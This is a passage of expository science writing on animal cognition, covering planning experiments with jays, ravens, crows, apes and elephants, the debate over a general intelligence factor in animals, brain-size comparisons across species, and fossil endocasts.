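Other experiments with jays tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. An animal that has eaten its fill of one food temporarily loses its appetite for that food but not for others, an effect called specific satiety. Correia and colleagues used this effect in 2007 to change what scrub-jays wanted when they hid food, and Cheke and Clayton did the same with Eurasian jays in 2012. Both teams reported that the birds preferred to store the food they would lack later, even when they had little appetite for it at the time.

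These results are the best evidence that an animal can act for a need it doesn't currently have. However, the birds hid and recovered food several times, so Amodio and colleagues explain that a jay could have found a useful food during the first recovery, remembered hiding it there, and hidden it there again in later rounds. This would require a good memory for particular events, but the bird would be repeating what had worked rather than imagining its future appetite.

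### Saving tools and tokens

Animals that don't live on stored food have also prepared for later. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a tube or a hook. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let the apes choose between the right tool and three useless objects. The apes had to leave, and could use the tool when they came back an hour later. The apes chose the right tool more often than the 25% expected by chance, and some kept it for 14 hours overnight. In a study published in 2008, chimpanzees and orangutans passed up a favourite treat for a tool that would get them a larger reward later.

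Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave similar problems to five ravens. The birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a bottle cap to a human for food. They also handled other objects and learned that these brought no reward. Ravens don't normally use tools or barter in the wild, so instincts for storing food are an unlikely explanation for the results.

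The day after the tool training, the ravens saw the baited box again but had no stone to open it with. Kabadayi and Osvath took the box away and, an hour later, let each bird choose one object from a set containing the stone and three distractors. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the choice, or 17 hours after it in another experiment. The ravens chose the right object much more often than expected by chance.

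Kabadayi and Osvath also offered the ravens a small piece of food they could eat at once. According to National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017), the birds passed it up over 70% of the time for the stone or token that would bring better food later. When they could use the stone or token immediately, they chose it almost every time. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can control themselves and take account of how long they must wait for a reward.

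### When the tool itself becomes valuable

Lind (2018) argued in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that training could explain these results. During training, food repeatedly followed the use of the stone, so the stone may have become rewarding in itself, as the crisp bag may have for the gulls.

Lind used a mathematical model to test whether this process was enough. Suppose an animal perceives S, does B and then perceives S′. The model stores two values: v, the value of doing B in response to S, and w, the learned value of S itself. After each step it updates them:

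$$\Delta v_{S\to B}=\alpha\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S=\alpha\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-w_S)$$

Here u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, and α determines how much the animal learns from each experience. Lind set α at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6. If the other learned values start at zero, the value of seeing the human rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time a raven gives the human a token and gets food. The next time the raven picks up a token and meets the human, the value of the token rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The ravens had at least 35 training trials with tokens, enough to raise the token's value to almost 6.

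The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value. If taking the token has a value of 6 and taking the small treat has a value of 2, the model will choose the token e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the treat. It compares only the objects' current values, although its behaviour looks like self-control for the sake of a later reward.

Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment and got results similar to the real ones. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ravens had, because they had more training and had learned to ignore the distractors. They did best when they could use the object immediately, because every correct choice then led straight to food. The simulated ravens were less successful with stones than the real ravens, perhaps because the real birds had years of experience with objects and people.

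The fit was worst for a control group in Mulcahy and Call's study. Apes in this group got the reward if they brought the tool back, but did not have to use it. They brought it back only 2 times out of 16. Mulcahy and Call took the difference as evidence that the other apes had planned to use their tools. Lind replied that the link between tool and reward was less obvious for the control apes, so they would have found it harder to learn.

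The simulations show that associative learning could have produced the ravens' and apes' choices, but not that it did. For instance, Lind had to choose values for the two foods because Kabadayi and Osvath had not measured how strongly the ravens preferred one to the other. Lind also compares the model to the AI programs that beat people at Go and chess. The comparison is misleading because those programs use learned values but also plan, by searching through possible future moves.

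An experiment with children supports Lind's concern. Dickerson and colleagues (2018) showed children a problem and then offered them two objects. Both had been rewarding before, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. In an ordinary spoon test, only one object has been rewarding, so a young child could pass without working out which object the future problem requires.

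Osvath and Persson had already argued against the idea that trained value explains everything. In an earlier study, chimpanzees had exchanged a particular object for food many times, yet failed to collect it when the exchange would take place an hour later. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because chimpanzees drawn only to the object with the best reward history should have taken it. But when Osvath and Persson trained two chimpanzees and two orangutans on a similar task, the apes saved the object for a later exchange, as Lind's model would predict.

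The two sides also use "planning" differently. In a 2018 reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no inborn tendency. Lind accepts that ravens do this. The model also meets the definition, but it can't compare possible futures, so it doesn't plan in the sense of working through outcomes before acting.

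### Crows and the right tool for tomorrow's problem

An animal that has been rewarded for using several objects needs more than their trained value to choose the one that a particular problem requires. Clayton and Thomas Suddendorf, who had often disagreed about animal foresight, worked together on a test of this kind, and they and their colleagues published their method before collecting the data. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) first taught crows to get food from a tube with a stick, from a platform with a stone and from a dispenser with a hook.

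In each trial, a crow saw one baited apparatus for a minute and then went into the next compartment. After five minutes, it could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes later, it could return to the apparatus with whatever it had chosen. The crows practised this sequence only with the tube, which required the stick. In the test, they saw the platform in half the trials and the dispenser in the other half, so the stick was always the wrong choice, even though it had recently brought the most food.

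Nine crows began training and four reached the test. One crow chose correctly in nine of its ten trials, two crows did so in seven, and the fourth in three. Choosing at random among the five objects would give two correct choices on average. Boeckle and colleagues also compared the results with a chance level of one in three, in case the crows never considered the ball or the apple, and the three best birds still did significantly better than chance.

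A simpler strategy could explain two of those three scores. Suppose a crow remembered only that it had not seen the tube, and so chose at random between the stone and the hook. It would be right in half the trials on average, and in seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time. Only the crow with nine correct choices did clearly better than chance.

Even that crow may not have imagined going back to the apparatus. It had learned that the stone worked the platform and the hook worked the dispenser, so it could have remembered what it saw five minutes earlier and picked the matching tool. Boeckle and colleagues thought associative learning was an unlikely explanation but could not completely rule it out. To test for it, they suggested removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that expects to use the apparatus should then take the apple, while one that only matches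 tools to what it has seen should still take the tool. The experiment also didn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, since the crows had no reason to want the meat less when choosing the tool than when using it.

### Preparing for two outcomes at once

People can prepare for several possible futures, such as rain and sunshine, when they know that only one will happen. Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a simple test of this ability. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube that divides into two branches, and it falls out of one exit or the other. The participant has to cover both exits to be sure of catching it.

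The test needs no spoken instructions, and covering both exits takes little effort for someone with two free hands. But *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future* warns that failure is hard to interpret, because children may fail for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Four-year-olds usually cover both exits from the first trial. Two-year-olds rarely do so at first, though some learn to. Three-year-olds do about as well as four-year-olds if someone first shows them both ways of trying to catch the reward.

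In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024), Redshaw and Suddendorf review their studies of 14 apes and monkeys. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without having seen anyone do it, so they were physically able to do it. But all five later went back to covering one exit. An animal that understood why it needed to cover both would have little reason to stop.

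Chimpanzees have done better in other tests. In one by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, a rock fell from a tube onto one of two trays of food, and chimpanzees had to hold a tray steady to keep its food. They were more likely to steady both trays when the tube was forked than when it was straight and they could tell where the rock would land. Redshaw and Suddendorf questioned the reasoning behind the study and its interpretation. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agreed in their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, that no single task can settle whether an animal represents alternative possibilities. In unpublished work by Warren and colleagues, 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both exits of a forked tube on their first trial, and three animals did so 18 times in a row. If those results hold up, some chimpanzees perform as well as four-year-old children.

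In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for 12 elephants in Thailand. An elephant could cover both exits by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest under the other. Each elephant had at least about 180 trials alone and a similar number with a partner.

Eight elephants covered both exits at least once, but only one, a 16-year-old female called Nammei, did it regularly. She started after 205 trials. In her next 192 trials alone, she covered both exits 89 times and caught the food 118 times (61.5%), significantly more than the 50% she could expect from covering one exit. Because she took so long to start and often went back to covering one exit, Hope and colleagues think she probably learned by trial and error.

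The other elephants may have had little reason to cover both. When Nammei did, she caught less than half of the food that fell on the curved side of her trunk. Even if she never missed on the other side, covering both would have raised her success only from 50% to about 74%, and the reward was a small piece of apple for an animal that can eat 250 kilograms of food a day. Over time, the elephants switched sides less often. They may have realised that the food was equally likely to fall on either side, or settled on the side where they thought they had caught more.

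Pairs of elephants caught the food in 60.1% of trials, but the food couldn't be shared and partners sometimes competed for the same exit. They covered both exits only 35% of the time. A pair can catch food more often than a single animal even if neither partner considers both possible outcomes.

The forked tube tests a different ability from the tool experiments. The reward falls within seconds, so the animal doesn't need to prepare for a distant event or a need it doesn't currently have. An animal that fails the test might still be able to plan for a single expected outcome.

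### What rat brains represent before a choice

Brain recordings provide evidence about what an animal represents before it acts. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular location. As a rat runs through a maze, its place cells become active in an order that matches its route.

The cells can also become active in sequence while the rat is still, such as when it pauses at a decision point in a maze (Davies and Clayton, 2024, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*). Just before a rat sets off towards a remembered goal, the sequences can represent possible paths there from its current position (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026, *Time in mind*). A rat's brain can therefore represent places the rat could go next, which Lind's model can't do.

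This is close to what the simulated prey did when they tried out routes before moving. However, the recordings don't by themselves show that the rat compares the paths and picks the better one. The same cells also replay recent routes, sometimes in reverse, while the rat pauses or sleeps, which may help it remember them. In a familiar maze, a rat also looks only a short way ahead, to food it probably already wants. The evidence supports short-range route planning much better than foresight.

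In humans, damage to the hippocampus can destroy both the ability to remember past events and the ability to imagine future ones. This finding does not show that rats and jays imagine the future in the same way as people do. Davies and Clayton point out that a bird's hippocampus receives less input than a mammal's from the regions that combine different kinds of information, so similar behaviour in jays and people may depend on different processes.

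### The dispute over foresight

Suddendorf and colleagues accept that animals can plan to some extent, but think their foresight is very limited. They give the example of two dolphins, Bob and Toby, that learned to drop four weights into a container to get a fish. When the experimenters moved the weights up to nearly 150 feet away, the dolphins gradually began to carry several at a time. In another task, the dolphins had to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside within about 15 seconds. When the stick was more than 80 feet away, they never fetched it before dropping the weight, so they ran out of time and eventually gave up.

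Mathias Osvath, who led the raven research, puts more weight on what animals achieve. He and Kabadayi answered critics in a 2018 article, *Contrary to the gospel, ravens do plan flexibly*. In a statement from Lund University, Osvath said that ravens combine self-control and several kinds of memory in similar ways to apes, although the two groups' last common ancestor lived as much as 320 million years ago. On this view, planning has evolved at least twice.

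Clayton also thinks that some of the abilities involved probably evolved separately in different lineages, though Pendleton and Clayton leave open how this happened. Clayton and Davies argue that researchers should study the components of memory separately, because an animal may have some but not others. They use the term "episodic-like memory" for animals because nobody can ask a jay whether it relives the past, and the same problem arises with imagining the future.

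The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an animal must do to count as planning ahead. Osvath and Kabadayi's definition requires a suitable choice about an unseen future in an unfamiliar kind of task. Suddendorf and colleagues want evidence that rules out learned associations, and they give more weight to failures that a little foresight would have prevented. The evidence fits a limited ability to plan in some animals, but no experiment has clearly shown the kind of foresight people use when they pack lunch after a large breakfast.

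### Stored food, scattered food and the next morning

Scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and ravens all store food, which suggests one pressure that could favour such abilities. A bird with many stores would benefit from knowing what it hid, where it hid it and how long ago. Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found in 1998 that scrub-jays remember all three. Once birds had learned that wax worms go bad but peanuts do not, they were more likely to look for worms 4 hours after storing them than 124 hours after.

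Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, suggest that food storing may have driven the evolution of memory for particular events, and that animals could then have used these memories to imagine future events. But they stress that researchers have not conclusively established any function for this kind of memory. It may have evolved for something else, such as keeping track of allies, or begun as a by-product.

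Storing food doesn't always favour flexible planning. The mountain chickadees with the best spatial memory lived longest, but those that adjusted best when their food moved did not. Canada jays failed the breakfast test even though they depend on stored food in winter. Such birds may need only an instinct to hide food and a good memory for places.

If ravens do plan for tools and tokens, an ability that evolved for storing food may carry over to quite different problems, which would be a step towards general intelligence. But if ravens choose these objects because they learned to value them in training, they are using associative learning, which is far more widespread.

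Great apes don't live on stored food, so their success needs another explanation. They may succeed because they have to find fruit that ripens at different times in scattered trees, which would favour animals that can work out where to go next. Place cells that represent paths to a remembered goal seem well suited to this kind of search, but rats have them too. Many monkeys also search for scattered fruit, yet monkeys have done poorly in tests of saving objects for later. Long-tailed macaques, for example, saved a tool for future use only after extensive training. These experiments can't identify the selection pressure responsible, because they did not systematically compare species that find food in different ways.

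The successful tests cover less than a day. The crows used their tools 10 minutes after choosing them, the scrub-jays stored food in the evening for the next morning, and the apes waited up to 14 hours and the ravens up to 17. Even these delays may reflect memory more than how far ahead the animals can think. One of Osvath and Persson's orangutans still exchanged the right object in all five trials after two years without training. An animal that has learned to value a tool may pick it up and keep it just as readily whether the reward is 17 minutes or 17 hours away.

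## Comparisons between species: general ability, brain size and ways of life

Ravens that save both tools and tokens might be using one ability to solve several kinds of problem, but a few tasks with five birds can't establish that. Psychologists look for general ability in animals by checking whether the animals' test scores yield a general factor, g, as people's do. To find out what favours such ability, biologists compare species that differ in diet, social life and brain size.

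### Finding a common factor

The psychologists start with a table of each animal's score on each test. They put the tests on a common scale and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between animals. If every test contributes to this sum in the same direction, they usually call it g.

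Reports of g nearly always give the share of variation that the component explains, which is easy to misread. If k tests all correlate with one another to the same degree, r, the share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Five completely unrelated tests therefore give 20%, and more than that in a small sample, where some tests will correlate by chance.

The evidence for g is strongest in mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes a series of experiments with five learning tasks, in which the first factor explained 38–43% of the variation. By the formula, that is an average correlation of roughly 0.23 to 0.29. Burkart and colleagues report that in a study of 43 mice, differences in fear, strength or sharpness of the senses did not explain this factor. They also report that mice with high scores explored more, but drugs that reduced anxiety increased exploration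 without improving the scores. High-scoring mice were also better at ignoring distractions and at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones.

Results from other animals vary more. A general factor explained 48% of the variation in 30 rhesus macaques but only 17% in 68 border collies. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also found a common factor in dogs, but calls it only a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures. Most bird species tested resemble mice in having a single general factor. Song sparrows had two, perhaps because individual birds' scores were inconsistent from year to year.

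Studies of g in chimpanzees have produced contradictory results. One team tested 106 chimpanzees on physical and social problems and found no g. Another tested 99 on most of the same problems, found g, and estimated its heritability at 0.53. The first team also found no g in 105 two-year-old children, so its negative result for chimpanzees may be due more to the tests or the statistics than to the apes.

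In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. A correlation of that size means that an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. Yet six tests that correlate this weakly would produce a first principal component that explains 32% of the variation, close to the figures other researchers have presented as evidence for g.

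The true correlations could be higher, because noise in the tests lowers the measured ones. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. Better tests might strengthen the case for g, but the existing ones show at most a modest tendency for the same animals to do well at everything.

### What a common factor can mean

Animals' scores on different tests could be correlated even if the animals cannot reason about new problems. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, which linked higher general scores to lower fledging success in a wild bird, points out that several tests may all depend on one simpler process, such as associative learning. A battery in which animals learn which colour, shape and place lead to food may measure little more than how quickly they form associations.

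Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, object that scores on different tests would correlate even in a species whose mind consisted entirely of specialised parts. Random changes to a complicated system usually make it worse, and a single mutation can impair several abilities at once. A mutation that slows all nerve signals, for instance, would impair an animal's memory for smells and its memory for places, even if separate mechanisms handled the two. Some individuals carry more such mutations than others, so they would tend to score worse on many tests. Arden and Zietsch therefore expect researchers to find g in most animal species, whether or not those species have general intelligence.

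Some evidence from humans supports this. People tend to score lower on cognitive tests if more of their genome consists of stretches inherited in identical copies from both parents, which expose the effects of harmful recessive genes. In another commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Ruben Arslan and colleagues note that test scores also correlate with health and height, which is hard to explain if g is purely a mental faculty. A third group of commentators suggests that animals may have several broad abilities, such as inference and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), with no single ability underlying them all.

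Burkart and colleagues agree that g needs independent confirmation. Their best evidence is that training mice on a demanding working-memory task raised the animals' g, which would be surprising if g reflected only how many harmful mutations they carried. Arslan and colleagues reply that similar training studies in humans have not shown that the benefits extend to unrelated abilities. A more direct test would be to teach animals a solution in one kind of task and see whether those with high g are better at applying it in another. Nobody had done this in rodents or primates when Burkart and colleagues reviewed the field.

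The two sides also disagree about what high heritability implies about selection. In chimpanzees, the tests most closely tied to g were the most heritable, and some researchers took this as a sign that selection had recently acted more strongly on the abilities those tests measure. Arden and Zietsch argue that, other things being equal, high heritability suggests weaker selection, because strong selection removes genetic differences.

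### Do some species do better at everything?

Researchers can also use species instead of individuals as the rows of the table. Burkart and colleagues call the resulting factor capital G to distinguish it from g. It measures whether some species outperform others across all kinds of tasks.

Robert Deaner and colleagues compared 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory task. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, with great apes at the top. Simon Reader and colleagues instead surveyed 62 primate species, counting published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. One factor explained 65% of the variation, and it correlated with both brain size and Deaner's laboratory measure.

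Burkart and colleagues think specialised mechanisms alone cannot easily explain why some species do better than others across many tasks. If minds contained only such mechanisms, each species should have its own set, suited to its own problems, and be good at some tasks and poor at others. But Arden and Zietsch point out that larger brains or better-insulated nerve fibres could improve many separate mechanisms at once. Species also differ in how well laboratory tasks suit their hands, eyes and habits, which could raise or lower all of a species' scores together.

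Some comparisons do not show this pattern. Researchers found no G when they tested 99 individuals from seven species of apes and monkeys on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores were too noisy, that the species were too similar, and that the specialities of particular species hid differences in general ability. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, are keener than gorillas and bonobos to get at hidden food.

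Learning can also make a general ability look like a specialised one. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. With practice, the skill becomes as fast and automatic as an instinct. Burkart and colleagues call such skills secondary modules, because a general ability to learn produced them. If different individuals practise different skills, scores on those skills may not correlate, even though the same general ability produced them all.

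### How social learning could make general ability pay

An animal that relies on general learning has to find out what to pay attention to, which of many actions to try, and whether something that works today will be good for it in the long run. Burkart and colleagues argue that learning from others helps with all three. Young orangutans, for example, are wary of anything they haven't seen their mother or another familiar orangutan handle, so they spend their time learning about foods that have kept an adult alive long enough to breed.

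This is the basis of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that animals get more useful skills out of the same brain tissue if they learn from each other. Suppose some extra tissue reduces an animal's fitness by 5%, but using it to extract insects from dead wood raises fitness by 20%. If an animal alone has a one-in-five chance of discovering the technique, its average gain is 4%, so selection will not favour the tissue. If watching its mother raises the chance to one in two, the average gain is 10% and the tissue can spread. The animal can benefit without imitating its mother precisely, since it may be enough to be drawn to the same log and then learn by trial and error.

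The hypothesis is meant to explain why more species aren't clever. Nearly any animal would benefit from remembering better where it has already fed, but only some can turn a larger brain into useful skills reliably enough. The young must also survive the slow development that a large brain requires. Species with many unavoidable deaths can't sustain such slow development, while species in which other adults help feed the young can sustain it more easily.

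Among primates and birds, species with more reported innovations also have more reports of social learning, as the hypothesis predicts. But the same correlation would arise if large brains evolved for some other reason and then made animals better at both. Arslan and colleagues add that to find out whether social learning strengthens the correlations between abilities, researchers need to measure individual differences in much less social animals, perhaps including octopuses.

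Burkart and colleagues contrast their account with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which the chickadee study did not support. Birds and mammals with larger brains are more likely to establish themselves when they arrive in a new region, so flexibility does seem to help them cope with change. But that benefit alone can't explain why other species, which also face change, have kept small brains.

### Why related species are not independent data

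Species in comparisons like these are not independent pieces of evidence, because related species can inherit the same traits from a shared ancestor. Suppose ten monkey species eat fruit and have large brains, while ten others eat leaves and have small brains. If all the fruit-eaters descend from one ancestor and all the leaf-eaters from another, diet and brain size may each have changed only once, with the living species inheriting the result.

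Biologists deal with this by using a phylogeny, the tree of descent that connects the species. They can calculate contrasts, which are differences between branches that split from a common ancestor, and ask whether the branch that moved towards fruit also evolved the larger brain. A more general method, phylogenetic regression, fits a line while allowing relatives to deviate from it in similar ways:

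$$y_i = a + b x_i + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(e_i,e_j)=\lambda\,\frac{t_{ij}}{T}$$

Here y might be the logarithm of a species' brain size and x the percentage of fruit in its diet. T is the age of the whole tree, and t is how long species i and j shared a lineage before they separated. Researchers estimate λ from the data. It ranges from 0, if related species deviate independently, to 1, if their deviations are as similar as shared ancestry alone would make them.

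*Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* estimated λ at 0.81–0.89 in an analysis of thumb and finger length in 95 living and fossil primates. If λ is 0.85 and the tree is 60 million years old, the deviations of two species that separated six million years ago would correlate at 0.77, so the second species would add little information beyond the first.

Correcting for shared ancestry has limits. If leaf-eating evolved only once, no calculation can separate its effect from that of anything else that changed on the same branch of the evolutionary tree. Researchers can also get different answers to the same question when they use different trees, species or assumptions about how traits evolve.

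### Companions or fruit

According to the social brain hypothesis, developed by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar and others, primates evolved large brains to manage their relationships. A monkey that keeps track of who supports whom can choose better allies, but this gets harder as the group grows, because five animals form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. Later versions of the hypothesis emphasise the strength of bonds more than the number of companions.

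In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches a similar conclusion about octopuses and their relatives. It suggests that fruit might matter to primate brain size because fruit-eaters have to remember where food is and extract some of it from shells or husks, and because the food provides more energy.

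These reasons have different implications for the evolution of intelligence. Finding fruit may be mentally demanding enough to have favoured larger brains. Alternatively, fruit may only have supplied the energy for a larger brain, while something else made it advantageous. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* takes the second view. Leaf-eaters have to stop feeding when their stomachs are full so that bacteria can ferment the leaves, which limits the energy available for a large brain. In 24 contrasts, branches with more fruit in the diet had larger brains for their body size, with a correlation of 0.415. Diet therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation, so much of the rest could have other causes.

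The argument continued after DeCasien and colleagues' result. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) described earlier findings as equivocal and repeated the comparison with a method that estimates adaptation and shared ancestry together. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

Diet and group size are only two of many proposed explanations for differences in brain size. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024), van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues list studies of various vertebrates that found significant correlations between brain size and other features, including pair bonds, cooperative breeding, female choice of mates, deception, home range size, seasonal climates and learned calls. Many of these features go together, so a study that measures only one can easily attribute another's effect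 to it.

Social skill can also evolve without much general ability. Spotted hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes on social problems, according to Burkart and colleagues, but there is no evidence that they are unusually good at anything else. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social problems but worse on physical ones.

### Brain size and test scores

Brain size is an indirect measure of ability, so some researchers compare species' performance directly. MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in mammals and birds in 2014. In one task, animals learned to take food from the end of an opaque tube. They then had to do the same with a transparent tube, instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the side. In another task, animals found food several times in one place, then watched the experimenter move the food and had to search in the new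 place.

Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better on the self-control tests, while brain size relative to the body had little effect and group size had none. In 11 species of primates, Burkart and colleagues found that these self-control scores accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Deaner's G, although the two sets of tests were independent. The tube task needs little reasoning, so self-control may be a large part of what G measures.

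Van Schaik and colleagues reached a similar result with memory, using tests by the ManyPrimates collaboration. In these tests, 421 animals from 41 species had to remember for up to 30 seconds which of three cups hid a reward. ManyPrimates had compared the scores with 11 features of the species' lives, including group size, the share of fruit in the diet and home range size, and found that none predicted performance.

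Absolute brain size did. In the 11 species with at least ten tested animals, the fitted line gives about 40% correct choices for a 10-gram brain and 66% for a 100-gram one, compared with 33% for guessing. Van Schaik and colleagues also tried the encephalization quotient, a common measure of relative brain size. It divides an animal's actual brain size by the size expected of a mammal of its weight, which in grams is

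$$0.12 \times (\text{body weight})^{0.667}$$

This formula predicts a 12-gram brain for a 1-kilogram animal and a 56-gram brain for a 10-kilogram animal. The quotient, which is actual brain size divided by predicted brain size, didn't predict memory scores at all. If general ability depends on the total amount of brain tissue, a gorilla may be better at these tasks than a small monkey with a larger brain for its size.

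Van Schaik and colleagues take their results as support for general ability, because a specialised memory should relate to a particular way of life or part of the brain. But the test may not have measured memory, since larger-brained species already did better when there was no delay, and their lead did not grow as the delay lengthened. These species may have paid more attention. Larger animals also tend to have larger brains, so the correlation between brain size and performance can't by itself rule out some other effect of body size.

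It is also unclear how more brain tissue would improve thinking. In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) argue that selection mainly adjusts what animals notice, how fast they learn and how quickly they forget. On their account, extra neurons help only if the animal's way of learning already requires it to store or connect more information.

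### Enlarged parts, small brains and similar minds

*Heliconius* butterflies show how specialised the benefits of extra brain tissue can be. Adults collect pollen, unlike their close relatives, and revisit the same plants along regular routes for weeks or months. Their mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that handle learning and memory, are about four times as large as in those species, relative to the rest of the brain. Most of the extra volume receives information from the eyes.

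*Enhanced long-term memory and increased mushroom body plasticity in Heliconius butterflies* reports that *Heliconius* and related butterflies all learned whether yellow or purple feeders contained food. After eight days without seeing the colours, *Heliconius* remembered which colour meant food much better than the other butterflies did.

In *Modality-specific long-term memory enhancement in Heliconius butterflies*, Hodge, Alcalde Anton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with smells. They trained two *Heliconius* species and two relatives to feed at either lemongrass or orange, choosing the smell each butterfly had initially liked less. All four species remembered the trained smell eight days later, and *Heliconius* did no better than the others. The researchers also trained butterflies on a colour and a smell together, then put the two cues in conflict. *Heliconius* did not rely on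 colour significantly more than a related species did, so a general shift of attention from smell to sight is unlikely to explain its better memory of colours.

The butterflies' improvement may not even extend to all visual learning. *Patterns of host plant use do not explain mushroom body expansion* reports that *Heliconius* as a group were no better than their relatives at learning shapes. A fourfold enlargement of a learning centre thus came with better memory for colours, and presumably for landmarks along a route, but no sign of greater overall ability.

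Relative to body size, fish brains are on average about a tenth as large as those of birds and mammals, yet some fish manage similar mental feats. Zegni Triki and colleagues, cited by Leadbeater and Thornton, suggest that vertebrates needed larger brains on land and in the air mainly to cope with gravity and with sights and sounds that carry further. Seeing further also made planning useful in Mugan and MacIver's simulations, but in this explanation it matters because it increases the work of sensing and moving. If Triki and colleagues are right, much of the difference in brain size between a fish and a bird is weak evidence about their general intelligence.

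Species with similar social skills can also live in very different societies. Rhesus macaques live in strict hierarchies, while Barbary macaques are much more tolerant. Schwob and colleagues gave both species a set of social tests and found no difference in skill. They suggest that a rhesus macaque may use its knowledge of what others can see to take food without a rival noticing, while a Barbary macaque may use it to coordinate friendly contact. Two species are too few to reject the social brain hypothesis, but the comparison shows why the type of society animals live in may be a poor guide to their abilities.

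### What changed first?

If fruit-eating primates have larger brains, better food may have allowed their brains to grow, or larger brains may have helped them find better food. Both may be true. In a 2025 study of 50 primate species, Potharlanka and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect by looking at genes linked to both diet and brain size, many of which influence metabolism or the growth of the nervous system. According to Leadbeater and Thornton's summary, the analysis indicates that improvements in diet led to stronger selection on genes that change relative brain size.

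They used phylogenetic path analysis, in which researchers draw several possible chains of cause and effect and calculate which fits the data best. The method can compare only the chains that the researchers include. If a longer lifespan led to both a better diet and a larger brain, for example, an analysis that left out lifespan could wrongly suggest that one caused the other.

Earlier work on brain genes is a reason for caution. *Equivocal evidence for a link between megalencephaly-related genes and primate brain size* examined genes in which mutations can make human brains abnormally large. For each gene, the researchers compared the rate of DNA changes that altered the protein with the rate of those that did not. A high ratio can be a sign that selection favoured changes to the protein. No gene's ratio was significantly linked to brain size across primates. Two genes appeared to show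 a link when the researchers left out a marmoset and a mouse lemur, whose ancestors' brains had shrunk, but neither link remained significant after they corrected for the number of genes tested.

Mauricio González-Forero and Aida Gómez-Robles point out that even if a correlation is real and its direction is known, an ability that animals now use for one purpose may have evolved for another. Monkeys may use large brains to keep track of allies although their ancestors evolved them to find fruit, or the reverse. Researchers can observe how diet, society and brain size combine in living species, but they can only infer from those combinations which changed first.

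## Fossil brains: mammals, birds and other vertebrates

Fossils have dates, so they can show the order of changes that biologists can only infer from living species. But brains almost never fossilise, so palaeontologists have to study the space inside the skull instead.

### What a skull preserves

An endocast is a cast of the space inside the skull, where the growing brain leaves an imprint on the bone. Some endocasts form naturally when sediment fills a skull and hardens, and researchers make others digitally from X-ray scans. According to *From fossils to mind*, an endocast can provide evidence of the brain's size and shape, the pattern of its folds, and the blood vessels in the membranes around it.

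The brain shares this space with fluid, membranes and blood vessels. It fills 30% of the space in the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, 31–42% in crocodilians and up to 100% in modern birds, according to *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* (Gardner, Baker and colleagues, 2025). To estimate an extinct animal's brain size, a palaeontologist first has to decide which living animals it resembled.

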